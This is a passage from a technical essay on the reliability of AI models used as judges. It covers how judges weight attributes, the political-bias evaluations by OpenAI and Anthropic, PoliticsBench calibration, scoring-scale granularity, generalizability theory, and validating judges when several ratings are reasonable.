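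Garg's experiment shows that a judge's character affects its scores, but it doesn't show which scores are right. A judge trained to be blunt and one trained to be gentle could both be applying "be kind" sensibly.

### What judges notice and what they weigh

A judge's values could affect its verdict by changing which attributes it detects in a response or how much weight it gives them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges pick the better response in 50,013 pairs, then asked the same judges which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, humour, empathy and correctness.

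Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner. Both figures exclude two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful.

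The 85.9% probably overstates how much judges agree, because it counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer regardless of the order of the responses, which leaves out cases where a judge was unsure. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of cases, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Guessing would give 50%. Many apparent differences in taste may therefore be disagreements about facts, which someone could check.

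To estimate the weights, Cao and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts each judge's choices from its attribute comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is positive if Response A has more of attribute $k$ and negative if Response B does, $w_k$ is the weight on that attribute, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into the probability that the judge chooses A. In the benefit-fraud example, two judges might agree that A does better on autonomy and B on avoiding harm. Suppose $b = 0$ and $d_k$ is 1 for autonomy and −1 for avoiding harm. A judge with weights of 1.5 on autonomy and 0.5 on avoiding harm would choose A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the other judge had these weights swapped, it would choose A with probability 0.27.

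The fitted weights were stable when the researchers split a judge's data in half and fitted each half separately, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The weights describe a judge's choices, not its internal workings, and a judge could combine attributes in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. But even when two judges agreed on all of at least 20 attributes, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

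These weights are fairly easy to change. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from labels that recorded which response was better. Average agreement with labels held out from training rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset where differences in style revealed which response was labeled better, but without it the average gain was still 3.99 points. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested both ways. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four.

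A developer can therefore steer a judge towards a chosen standard, but that standard has to come from the labels. Longer answers tended to win in one of the datasets, which was labelled by an AI system, and to lose in another, which took its labels from a benchmark. Reweighting would lead a judge to score longer answers higher on the first dataset and lower on the second.

### The need for a neutral point

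We can check a thermometer in melting ice because everyone agrees it should read 0°C. To correct a judge for political bias in the same way, a developer needs a response that everyone agrees has no political lean.

An answer to "Should the country accept more refugees?" might give three arguments on each side, at equal length. It is neutral if neutrality means equal space. If 70% of the public opposes accepting more, someone who wants coverage to reflect public opinion could say the answer leans towards accepting them. Someone else might say the stronger evidence should get more space, whichever side it supports. A judge applying any of these standards would find bias in answers that satisfy the other two.

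None of the standards is obviously wrong, and rewriting the answer can't show which is right. The test for bullet points worked because people already agreed that the two versions deserved the same score, whereas they disagree about what score an answer deserves for political fairness.

A developer can still choose a standard and test a judge against it. The standard is often in the rubric or a set of example answers, where few readers will notice it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose different standards for the political evaluations they published in late 2025.

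### OpenAI's political-bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts, made up of five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in between. On immigration, the charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI took the topics from US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting.

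GPT-5 Thinking, the judge, scores each response for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one;
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

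OpenAI's judge model lists the problems it finds under each kind of political bias, scores them, and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the earlier GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is partly low because people seldom ask slanted political questions. If only 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

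OpenAI's neutral point is a set of reference responses it created to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec. OpenAI checked the judge's scores against these responses while refining the judge's instructions, and it describes no other check on the judge. This check can show whether the judge applies the standard OpenAI intended, but not whether conservatives and liberals would both consider the result fair. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, was also scoring its own responses.

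Even the reference responses, which OpenAI considers objective, did not score 0 under what it calls a strict rubric. GPT-4o's score of 0.107 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the reference responses scored on the same prompts. If they averaged 0.05, they would show nearly half as much apparent bias as GPT-4o.

Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along more readily with liberal users, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative, or the judge may have been more sensitive to liberal slant. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent measure of how charged each prompt is, and liberals and conservatives might well disagree about that too.

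### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares responses in pairs, which avoids having to place any single response on a political scale. A model gets two prompts on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The full set has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Each essay can be as partisan as the user wants, provided the other is equally good.

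The judge also records whether responses acknowledge opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses to help. The main results were:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, standing instructions that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The choice of criterion also mattered. Llama 4 scored far below Grok 4 on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views almost as often (31% of the time, against 34%).

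The neutral point here is equal treatment of the two sides. That seems reasonable for persuasive essays, but some of the prompts ask what research supports a position. If one position has ten good studies behind it and the other has two weak ones, an accurate model will give answers of unequal strength. Anthropic's guidelines call for factual accuracy, and for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so they don't require equal treatment in every case. Applying them means deciding which political questions have a consensus answer.

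Anthropic checked its judge more thoroughly than OpenAI did. On a subsample of prompts, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The overall scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the tested models had a correlation of 0.86.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The six models were even-handed in 89.5% of cases on average. Two judges that each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree 81% of the time, so 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. If the 0.86 is a correlation across six models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

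The checks make it unlikely that the results depend on some quirk of Sonnet 4.5. But they only test whether the judges agree, and judges that agree can still be unfair. People may agree less than the judges partly because they are careless, or because liberals and conservatives see different responses as even-handed. If the reason is political, the judges could be more consistent because they all lean towards one side's idea of fairness.

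### The PoliticsBench controls

A small calibration test shows that agreement between judges can reveal little about a leaning they share. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios about political conflicts, such as a city installing AI cameras to stop muggings. Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. A formula combined these scores into an overall score from −100 (entirely right) to 100 (entirely left).

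Khetan and Khetan chose judges for their different political leanings. In their early experiments, Grok 4.1 was the furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet relatively central. They acknowledge that this ordering came from their own benchmark, not an independent standard. The three judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91.

The researchers also gave the judges three control responses: one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges agreed most closely on the balanced response, with a standard deviation of only 1.59 across judges. If that response was balanced and the judges were accurate, it should have scored about 0 rather than 15.5.

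The result could mean that all three judges score responses too far to the left. It could also mean that the "balanced" response leaned left and the judges were right to say so. If each judge's score is the response's true position plus a shared offset, the same three scores fit very different accounts:

| Assumption | Shared offset | True position of left control | True position of "balanced" control | True position of right control |
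|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges are accurate | 0 | 50.1 | 15.5 | −62.3 |
| The balanced control is exactly balanced | 15.5 | 34.6 | 0 | −77.8 |
| The left and right controls are equally extreme | −6.1 | 56.2 | 21.6 | −56.2 |

In the last row, the judges score everything too far to the *right*, and the "balanced" response leans further left than its score indicates. The three scores alone can't show which row is correct. The offset could also vary between responses, which would allow even more possibilities.

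The high kappas can't help. Khetan and Khetan weighted their kappa by the size of each disagreement. For two judges it equals

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means. Two judges with the same mean, standard deviations of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 have a kappa of 0.9. If one of them starts adding 3 points to every score, kappa falls to 0.70. If both add 3 points, the means still match and kappa returns to 0.9. Kappa detects a leaning that one judge has and the other lacks, but not one that they share.

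Using judges with different politics reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models that give different political answers may still have learned similar ideas of what counts as moderate. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help, whether all judges count equally or, as in *EigenBench* (2025), judges that score well themselves count for more.

### A left-leaning formula

The 15.5 might not come from anyone's politics. One of the five left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing values, and one of the five right-wing traits is "moral certainty". A balanced response will naturally score high on the former and low on the latter. Imagine that it gets 10 out of 20 on the other eight traits, which cancel out, but 19 for nuanced pragmatism and 3 for moral certainty. The formula subtracts 10 from each score and multiplies by a weight, which is 0.875 for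 nuanced pragmatism and −1 for moral certainty. The overall score is then

$$0.875 \times 9 + (-1) \times (-7) \approx 14.9$$

The judges' scores produced almost exactly this result, without any political content in the response or political leaning in the judges. The balanced response's ten trait scores would show whether this happened.

The same two traits account for nearly a third of the 45-point gap between Claude and Grok in the table of scores by trait. Grok scored 17.87 for moral certainty and Claude 10.04. Whether moral certainty is right-wing is open to dispute, since plenty of people on the left are very sure of their moral views.

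The choice of zero also affects the main finding, which is that seven of the eight models lean left. In the trait table, those seven have overall scores from 14.2 to 27.6. If neutral is 15.5 instead of 0, Gemini falls slightly to the right of it and the other six lean left by between 4.5 and 12.1 points. (Khetan and Khetan also give a second, mostly higher set of overall scores, on which all seven would still lean left.)

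Khetan and Khetan suggest that future versions of their test pair each scenario with its opposite. For example, a right to refuse service on religious grounds could be paired with a duty to serve everyone regardless of faith. This would make their test more like Anthropic's and would expose a judge that treats the two sides differently. But a developer would still have to decide whether the two scenarios are true opposites and deserve the same treatment.

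They could also ask people on both sides to rate the controls. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. If both groups also placed the balanced control left of centre, the direction of the judges' 15.5 would be right by the standards of American users. If both placed it in the centre, the error would come from the judges or the formula. If Republicans placed it on the left and Democrats on the right, no correction to the judges' scores would satisfy both groups.

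## Does a finer scale carry more information?

A 0–100 scale carries more information than a 1–5 rating or a yes/no verdict, but much less than it could, because judge models use few of its 101 values. A finer scale also doesn't resolve some of the biggest doubts about a contested score, such as whether another judge would have given a similar one.

### What the gaps between scores mean

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal because they show that the runner in seventh place beat the runner in eighth, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 7°C to 8°C is the same size as the step from 8°C to 9°C.

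Nothing in the way a judge model produces scores out of 10 makes the steps between them equal, even though the scores look like an interval scale. A judge might give 7 or 8 to any decent response and keep 9 for the rare excellent one. The step from 8 to 9 would then represent a much larger difference in quality than the step from 7 to 8.

This matters whenever someone averages scores. In the benefit-fraud example, Response B beat Response A by 7.0 to 6.5 when the two principles had equal weight, but that average treated every point as worth the same. Response A scored 9 for autonomy, and if the step from 8 to 9 was worth more than two ordinary points, Response A should have come first.

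Averages can mislead in comparisons between models too. Suppose one model's two responses score 6 and 9, and another model's score 7 and 7. The first model has the higher average, 7.5 against 7. Relabelling the levels without changing their order could turn 7 into 8.5, and the second model would then win by 8.5 to 7.5. If the scale is only ordinal, both sets of labels are equally good and the averages can't settle which model did better. Picking the highest-scoring response and taking the median of five scores, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec evaluation, are both safe because they depend only on the order of the scores.

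Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found clear evidence that judges don't treat score labels as interchangeable. They had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on several scales, including 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. The second scale is the first with 4 subtracted from every score. On the −3 to 3 scale, the judges rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges probably took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of halfway between the least and the most toxic. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on the 1–7 scale. The effect shrank when the prompt explained in detail what each score meant, and was much smaller when the same models rated how positive or negative a sentence was.

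### Effective levels

A judge with a 0–100 scale may use only a handful of its values. The number of effective levels takes account of this:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses that receive score $i$. The sum is the probability that two responses picked at random have the same score, so $D$ is the number of equally used levels that would produce ties at the same rate.

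Suppose a judge gives 10% of responses a score of 75, 40% an 80, 30% an 85 and 20% a 90. The chance that two randomly chosen responses tie is the sum of the squared shares, $0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.30$. The judge has 101 scores available, but responses tie as often as they would on a scale with $1/0.30 \approx 3.3$ equally used levels.

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured this for three judge models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano. The judges scored the overall quality of 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, using instructions that differed only in the format of the verdict. Three of the five formats were pointwise, meaning the judge scored each response by itself. In the fourth, the judge compared each response with a fixed response to the same prompt, and in the fifth, with every other response to that prompt. The table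 gives the range across the three judges for the pointwise formats.

| Format | Available scores | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top pick matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels. A second formula, based on entropy, gives 9 to 12 levels on the 0–100 scale, so Gondara and colleagues report an overall range of 7 to 12. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values and strongly favored multiples of five. DeepSeek gave a multiple of five 99.6% of the time, and four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) made up 70% of its verdicts.

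The finer scale was still useful. With a yes/no verdict, most prompts had at least two responses tied at the top, so a developer looking for the best one would have had to pick at random. The top pick on the 0–100 scale was also more likely to be one that GPT-4 had rated best, although this compares it with another model's ratings, not people's. Random choice would have matched GPT-4 36% of the time.

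Kendall's tau-b, a common statistic, can hide this problem because it adjusts for ties. Suppose the correct order of three responses is X, Y, Z, and a yes/no judge accepts X and Y but rejects Z. The judge scores 0.82 out of 1 on tau-b, but 0.67 on tau-a, a version that doesn't adjust for ties. A developer who uses the judge to find the best response will pick X only half the time. In the study, the yes/no format ranked first on tau-b for two of the three judges, but last on tau-a for two.

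### What happened after training

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the format affected models trained with these scores. For each format, they took DeepSeek's highest-scoring response to each prompt, broke ties at random, and kept the top 10, 25 or 50% of those responses. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, on each selection. They trained 66 models in total, including comparison groups such as models trained on random responses. Four judge models compared the trained models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated highest.

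With half of the prompts kept, models trained on responses chosen by 0–100 scores won on 4 to 9 more prompts per hundred than models trained on random ones, depending on which of the four judges evaluated them. The gain was 5 to 11 with 1–5 ratings and 3 to 9 with yes/no verdicts. No format significantly beat another under more than one judge.

The yes/no format is probably a little worse than the finer scales. It trailed the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons (four judges at three selection rates) and the 0–100 scale in 11 of them. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about three to five wins per hundred, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage for the finer scales.

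Training may also have been an insensitive test, because many different selections seem to have been good enough. Models trained on a random tenth of the prompts did almost as well as a model trained on every response in the pool. When two formats were each used to select half of the prompts' top responses, an average of only 15% of the examples selected with either format were selected with both, yet the resulting models performed similarly. With a principle like kindness, training on two selections that overlap so little might produce noticeably different behaviour, which a general comparison of answers could miss.

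### Which scale agrees best with people?

Effective levels measure how often scores tie, not whether the differences between scores mean anything. Adding a random decimal to every score would remove nearly all the ties without adding any information.

In ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for meeting assistants, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed only three distinguishable groups among the ten values: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites this result as the reason for giving its own judge a three-value scale. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4, which is now an old model.

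*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that twelve graduate students and six models gave to 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one group's scores are consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

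Agreement therefore didn't rise or fall steadily with the length of the scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so someone using 0–5 could be as precise as someone using 0–100. The study is about how people and models use different ranges of numbers. The best scale depended on the benchmark: 0–100 for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, 0–10 for MT-Bench, and 0–5 for the other four. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be chance.

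Li and colleagues also checked whether each model's scores stayed consistent when only the scale changed. Scores were highly consistent on sentence similarity and toxicity, with average intraclass correlations of about 0.95, but much less consistent on MT-Bench (0.74). Contested values don't seem to explain the lower consistency on MT-Bench, because scores on a benchmark of moral choices were as consistent as any, at 0.96.

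On MT-Bench, human and model scores differed by an average of 8.5% of the 0–5 scale, less than the 10.2% on sentence similarity. But the intraclass correlation between people and models was only 0.52 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.91 on sentence similarity. A narrow range of quality among the MT-Bench responses might explain the lower correlation, because small errors can easily change the order of responses that all deserve about the same score.

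Other researchers have found modest benefits from finer scales, or no clear pattern. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all their scores to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the two finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 for the two coarser ones. Some of that difference comes from the trouble with the −3 to 3 scale. The choice of judge model caused more variation overall than the scale did, and averaging three different models cut the error in the average ratings by more than a third. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of small open model and dataset. Each range was best in at least one.

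### Using the judge's probabilities

Developers can often get more detail from a judge without changing the scale at all. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose a judge assigns 50% to 7, 40% to 8 and 10% to 6 for one response, and 50% to 7, 40% to 6 and 10% to 8 for another. If the developer takes the most likely score, both responses get 7. Probability-weighted scoring takes the average instead:

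$$0.5 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 6 = 7.3$$

The same calculation gives 6.7 for the second response, which breaks the tie.

A judge's probability-weighted average score contains information that its single most likely score leaves out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models as judges on pairs of responses in which the better one was already labelled. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. On those pairs, the averages were 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

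Lengthening GPT-4o's scale from 9 levels to 99 didn't have the same effect. Its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. Llama 3.1 8B's tie rate did fall, but only from 35% to 24%.

These tests favour cases with a clear answer. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge's slight preference for one response may reliably indicate which answer contains a mistake, but not which of two sensible replies is kinder.

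A judge's probabilities are less useful if it reasons before giving a score. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first, its probabilities were much more concentrated on one score, and their average standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Bai and colleagues saw the same thing when they developed Constitutional AI. Once the judge has written its reasoning, its probabilities mostly reflect which score follows from that reasoning and miss how else it might have reasoned.

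Repeated scoring can recover some of that variation. If a developer runs the judge 20 times and it gives 8 in eight runs, 7 in ten and 6 in two, the average is again 7.3. Taking the median instead reduces the effect of unusual runs but leaves the result on the original scale. Developers need to check that each run generates a new score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the repeated requests in one study at first returned stored copies of earlier answers, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

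More runs show more clearly which answer a judge usually gives, but they improve accuracy only if that answer is correct. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about majority votes. If a judge picks the correct answer in 40% of runs, a single run is right 40% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

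To see what repetition can and can't fix, it helps to split a score into parts:

- The response part is what all the judges would agree on if each could score the response many times.
- The response-by-judge part is how much one judge consistently favours or marks down this particular response, compared with other judges.
- Noise is whatever changes from one run to the next.

(A judge may also be strict with every response, but that doesn't affect the order.) Researchers in educational testing have long used this method, called generalizability theory, to separate students' ability from examiners' quirks. If $J$ judges score each response $n$ times and the developer averages the results, the share of the variance that comes from the response part is

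$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{RJ}^2}{J} + \dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{Jn}}$$

where $\sigma_R^2$, $\sigma_{RJ}^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the response part, the response-by-judge part and the noise. This is the dependable share, meaning the part that should carry over to a different set of judges.

Suppose all three variances equal 1. A single score from one judge then has a dependable share of 1/3. If the developer asks the same judge 100 times, the noise almost disappears, but the judge's own reading of the principle remains, so the share rises only to $1/(1 + 1 + 0.01)$, or about 1/2. Asking five judges once each raises it to $1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) \approx 0.71$ with a twentieth as many queries.

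The same sums show that a finer scale can add little. If a judge's scores out of 10 have a variance of 2.25 before rounding, divided equally among the three parts, the dependable share for one judge is 0.33. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds an error of up to half a point either way, with a variance of about 1/12, which lowers the share to 0.32. If the judge uses only every other number, the share is about 0.29. An infinitely fine scale could recover only those few hundredths, while adding four more judges would more than double the share.

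Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates scores for 120 emails in which language learners ask a professor for more time, and also treats the wording of the judge's instructions as a source of variation. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at about 0.93, but the dependable share was 0.74 for a single run and only 0.78 for five. Using four prompts with each of three models raised it to 0.93. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and don't measure how good real judges are.

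Anand applied the method to 350,000 real judgements to measure how well judges distinguish models rather than single responses. Nine judges used a 0-to-5 scale to score answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Adding test questions can reduce the noise in such a comparison, but it doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for certain systems. On MT-Bench questions, the dependable share for one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were added. Excluding three judges that Anand had included for testing, one of them deliberately weak, raised the limit to 0.80.

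Published results often report differences finer than this. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points out of 5 before Anand could be confident that the gap wasn't due to the choice of judge and questions. Using all 80 MT-Bench questions would lower that only to 0.54. Anand found 17 papers claiming improvements on MT-Bench, with a median gain equivalent to 0.17 points, and all 17 gains were too small to pass the test. Many of them might well appear again with the same judge, but another judge could easily rank the systems differently. Anand used a generic scoring rubric for this test. With MT-Bench's own instructions, the threshold at 30 questions was slightly lower, at 0.56.

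Judges did best with the coarsest format, in which they only had to say whether a system's answer was better than a fixed rival's. The limit for one judge rose to 0.986 once Anand had balanced the order of the answers. This part of the study covered just 11 systems, but it shows that a verdict with two possible values can be more dependable than a score with many. Even so, with one judge and 500 questions, two systems could be told apart only if their win rates differed by at least about ten percentage points.

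### When the judge's part is not an error

The formula treats everything outside the response part as error, which is reasonable when judges are grading arithmetic. On a contested criterion, some of the response-by-judge part is legitimate disagreement. If one judge gives Response C a 9 for avoiding harm in every run and another gives it a 3 because they interpret "harm" differently, the formula counts the difference as error, just as it would if the difference came from one judge's bias toward bullet points. As with human raters, a developer can get some idea of how much is legitimate disagreement by removing possible causes one at a time and seeing how far the response-by-judge part falls.

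Whether the remainder counts as error depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. If a developer only wants to know one judge's settled view, that judge's reading is part of the answer. In the example with equal variances, the dependable share for that purpose is 2/3 for one run and over 99% for 100 runs. The same 100 runs can still be a mediocre measure of what judges in general would say. Kishore makes the same distinction and warns that the higher figure supports only the narrower claim about one judge.

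The response part also includes any bias that all the judges share, so it doesn't reflect quality alone. Kishore built a preference for longer emails into the simulated scores, and the scores still passed every check on reliability and on agreement with human raters. Only a direct test for length revealed the bias.

The dependable share also depends on which responses the judge scores. In the equal-variance example, one judge asked once has a share of 1/3. For the same judge, the share would be 2/3 if the variance in response quality were 4, and 1/9 if it were 0.25. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect in KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. In simulations of a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the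 answers differed from one another. A developer who measures reliability on a mixture of excellent and terrible responses will overestimate how well the judge can rank four good ones.

### What happens when developers pick the top score

When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, that response is likely to be good, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it.

Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$ standard deviations of quality above average. Half of that 2.5 is error, because quality and error contribute equally to the scores. The winner's quality is therefore only 1.25 above average,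 compared with 1.77 if the judge were perfect.

Adding candidates improves the winner but inflates its score just as fast. With 100 candidates, the top score is about 3.5 above average and the winner's quality is 1.77. A perfect judge would have achieved the same quality with 16 candidates.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which the response part, the response-by-judge part and the noise each had a variance of 1. There are 16 candidates, and "quality" means whatever the judges agree on.

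| Judges and runs | Dependable share | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 0.33 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| One judge, 100 times | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Five judges, once each | 0.71 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Five judges, 20 times each | 0.83 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The least reliable method produces the highest winning score, so a developer who compares methods by their winning scores would choose the worst one.

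In the second row, nearly all of the excess comes from the judge's own reading, because 100 runs have removed the noise. If the principle is "be kind", the winning response was chosen partly for its kindness and partly for how well it fits this judge's reading of kindness. The same judge would score it about 2.5 again, which would seem to confirm the result, but a different judge would score it about 1.2 on average. On a contested criterion, that lower score might reflect another defensible reading of kindness, and the developer couldn't determine from the two scores which reading to prefer.

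## How can a judge be tested when several ratings are right?

Developers can ask people which ratings they would accept as reasonable, instead of making them pick one, and compare the judge's ratings with those answers. They can also run tests that need no human scores, such as editing a response in a way that should lower its score and checking whether it does. These tests can expose a faulty judge, but a judge can pass all of them and still interpret the principle in a way that few people share.

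### The usual test

In the usual test, several people rate each response, the developer takes the majority's rating as the correct label, and the judge gets a point for each label it matches. This works well if the minority made mistakes, as when two people add up a bill correctly and a third gets it wrong.

A majority vote discards the minority's ratings, even though the minority may have good reasons for them on a contested criterion. Rating instructions also usually make each person pick one option, so someone who found several options reasonable looks as certain as someone who found only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) focus on this second problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. In their terms, a person's response set is all the ratings the person considers reasonable for an item, and a forced choice is the single rating the person has to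 pick.

### Forced choices and response sets

Suppose 100 people label a comment. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If the people who are torn pick "toxic" one time in ten, 43 people in total say "toxic" and 57 say "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues write this relation as $O = F\theta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.43\\0.57\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.1\\0&1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.3\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

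Here $\theta$ gives the share of people with each response set, $F$ gives the probability that someone with a given response set picks each option, and $O$ gives the share of people who pick each option.

Suppose a developer runs two judge models on the same comment many times. Judge 1 has the same response sets as the people, in the same proportions, but always outputs "toxic" when a response set contains more than one rating, so it outputs "toxic" 70% of the time. Judge 2's response sets each contain only one rating.

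| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 57% |
| Both are reasonable | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Picks "toxic" | 43% | 70% | 43% |
| Majority label | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| Accepts "toxic" | 70% | 70% | 43% |
| Accepts "not toxic" | 60% | 60% | 57% |

The usual test fails Judge 1 and passes Judge 2, even though Judge 1 interprets the comment as people do. Kappa has the same problem because it is calculated from the same labels. Comparing the full split of picks instead of the majority doesn't fix this here, because Judge 2's 43–57 split is identical to the people's.

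Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the last two rows. The squared distance between the people's pair of figures and the judge's is 0 for Judge 1 and $0.27^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.074$ for Judge 2. A cruder measure, called coverage, is whether the judge's pick is among the options that enough people accept. If "enough" means half, both labels qualify for this comment. Neither judge is then unfairly marked wrong, but a judge that picked labels at random would pass too.

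Forced choices alone can't show how many people would have accepted either label. A 43–57 split fits the first and third columns of the table equally well. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can infer response sets from forced choices unless the task is fully specified, for instance by including a clearly defined "maybe" option for people who would accept both labels.

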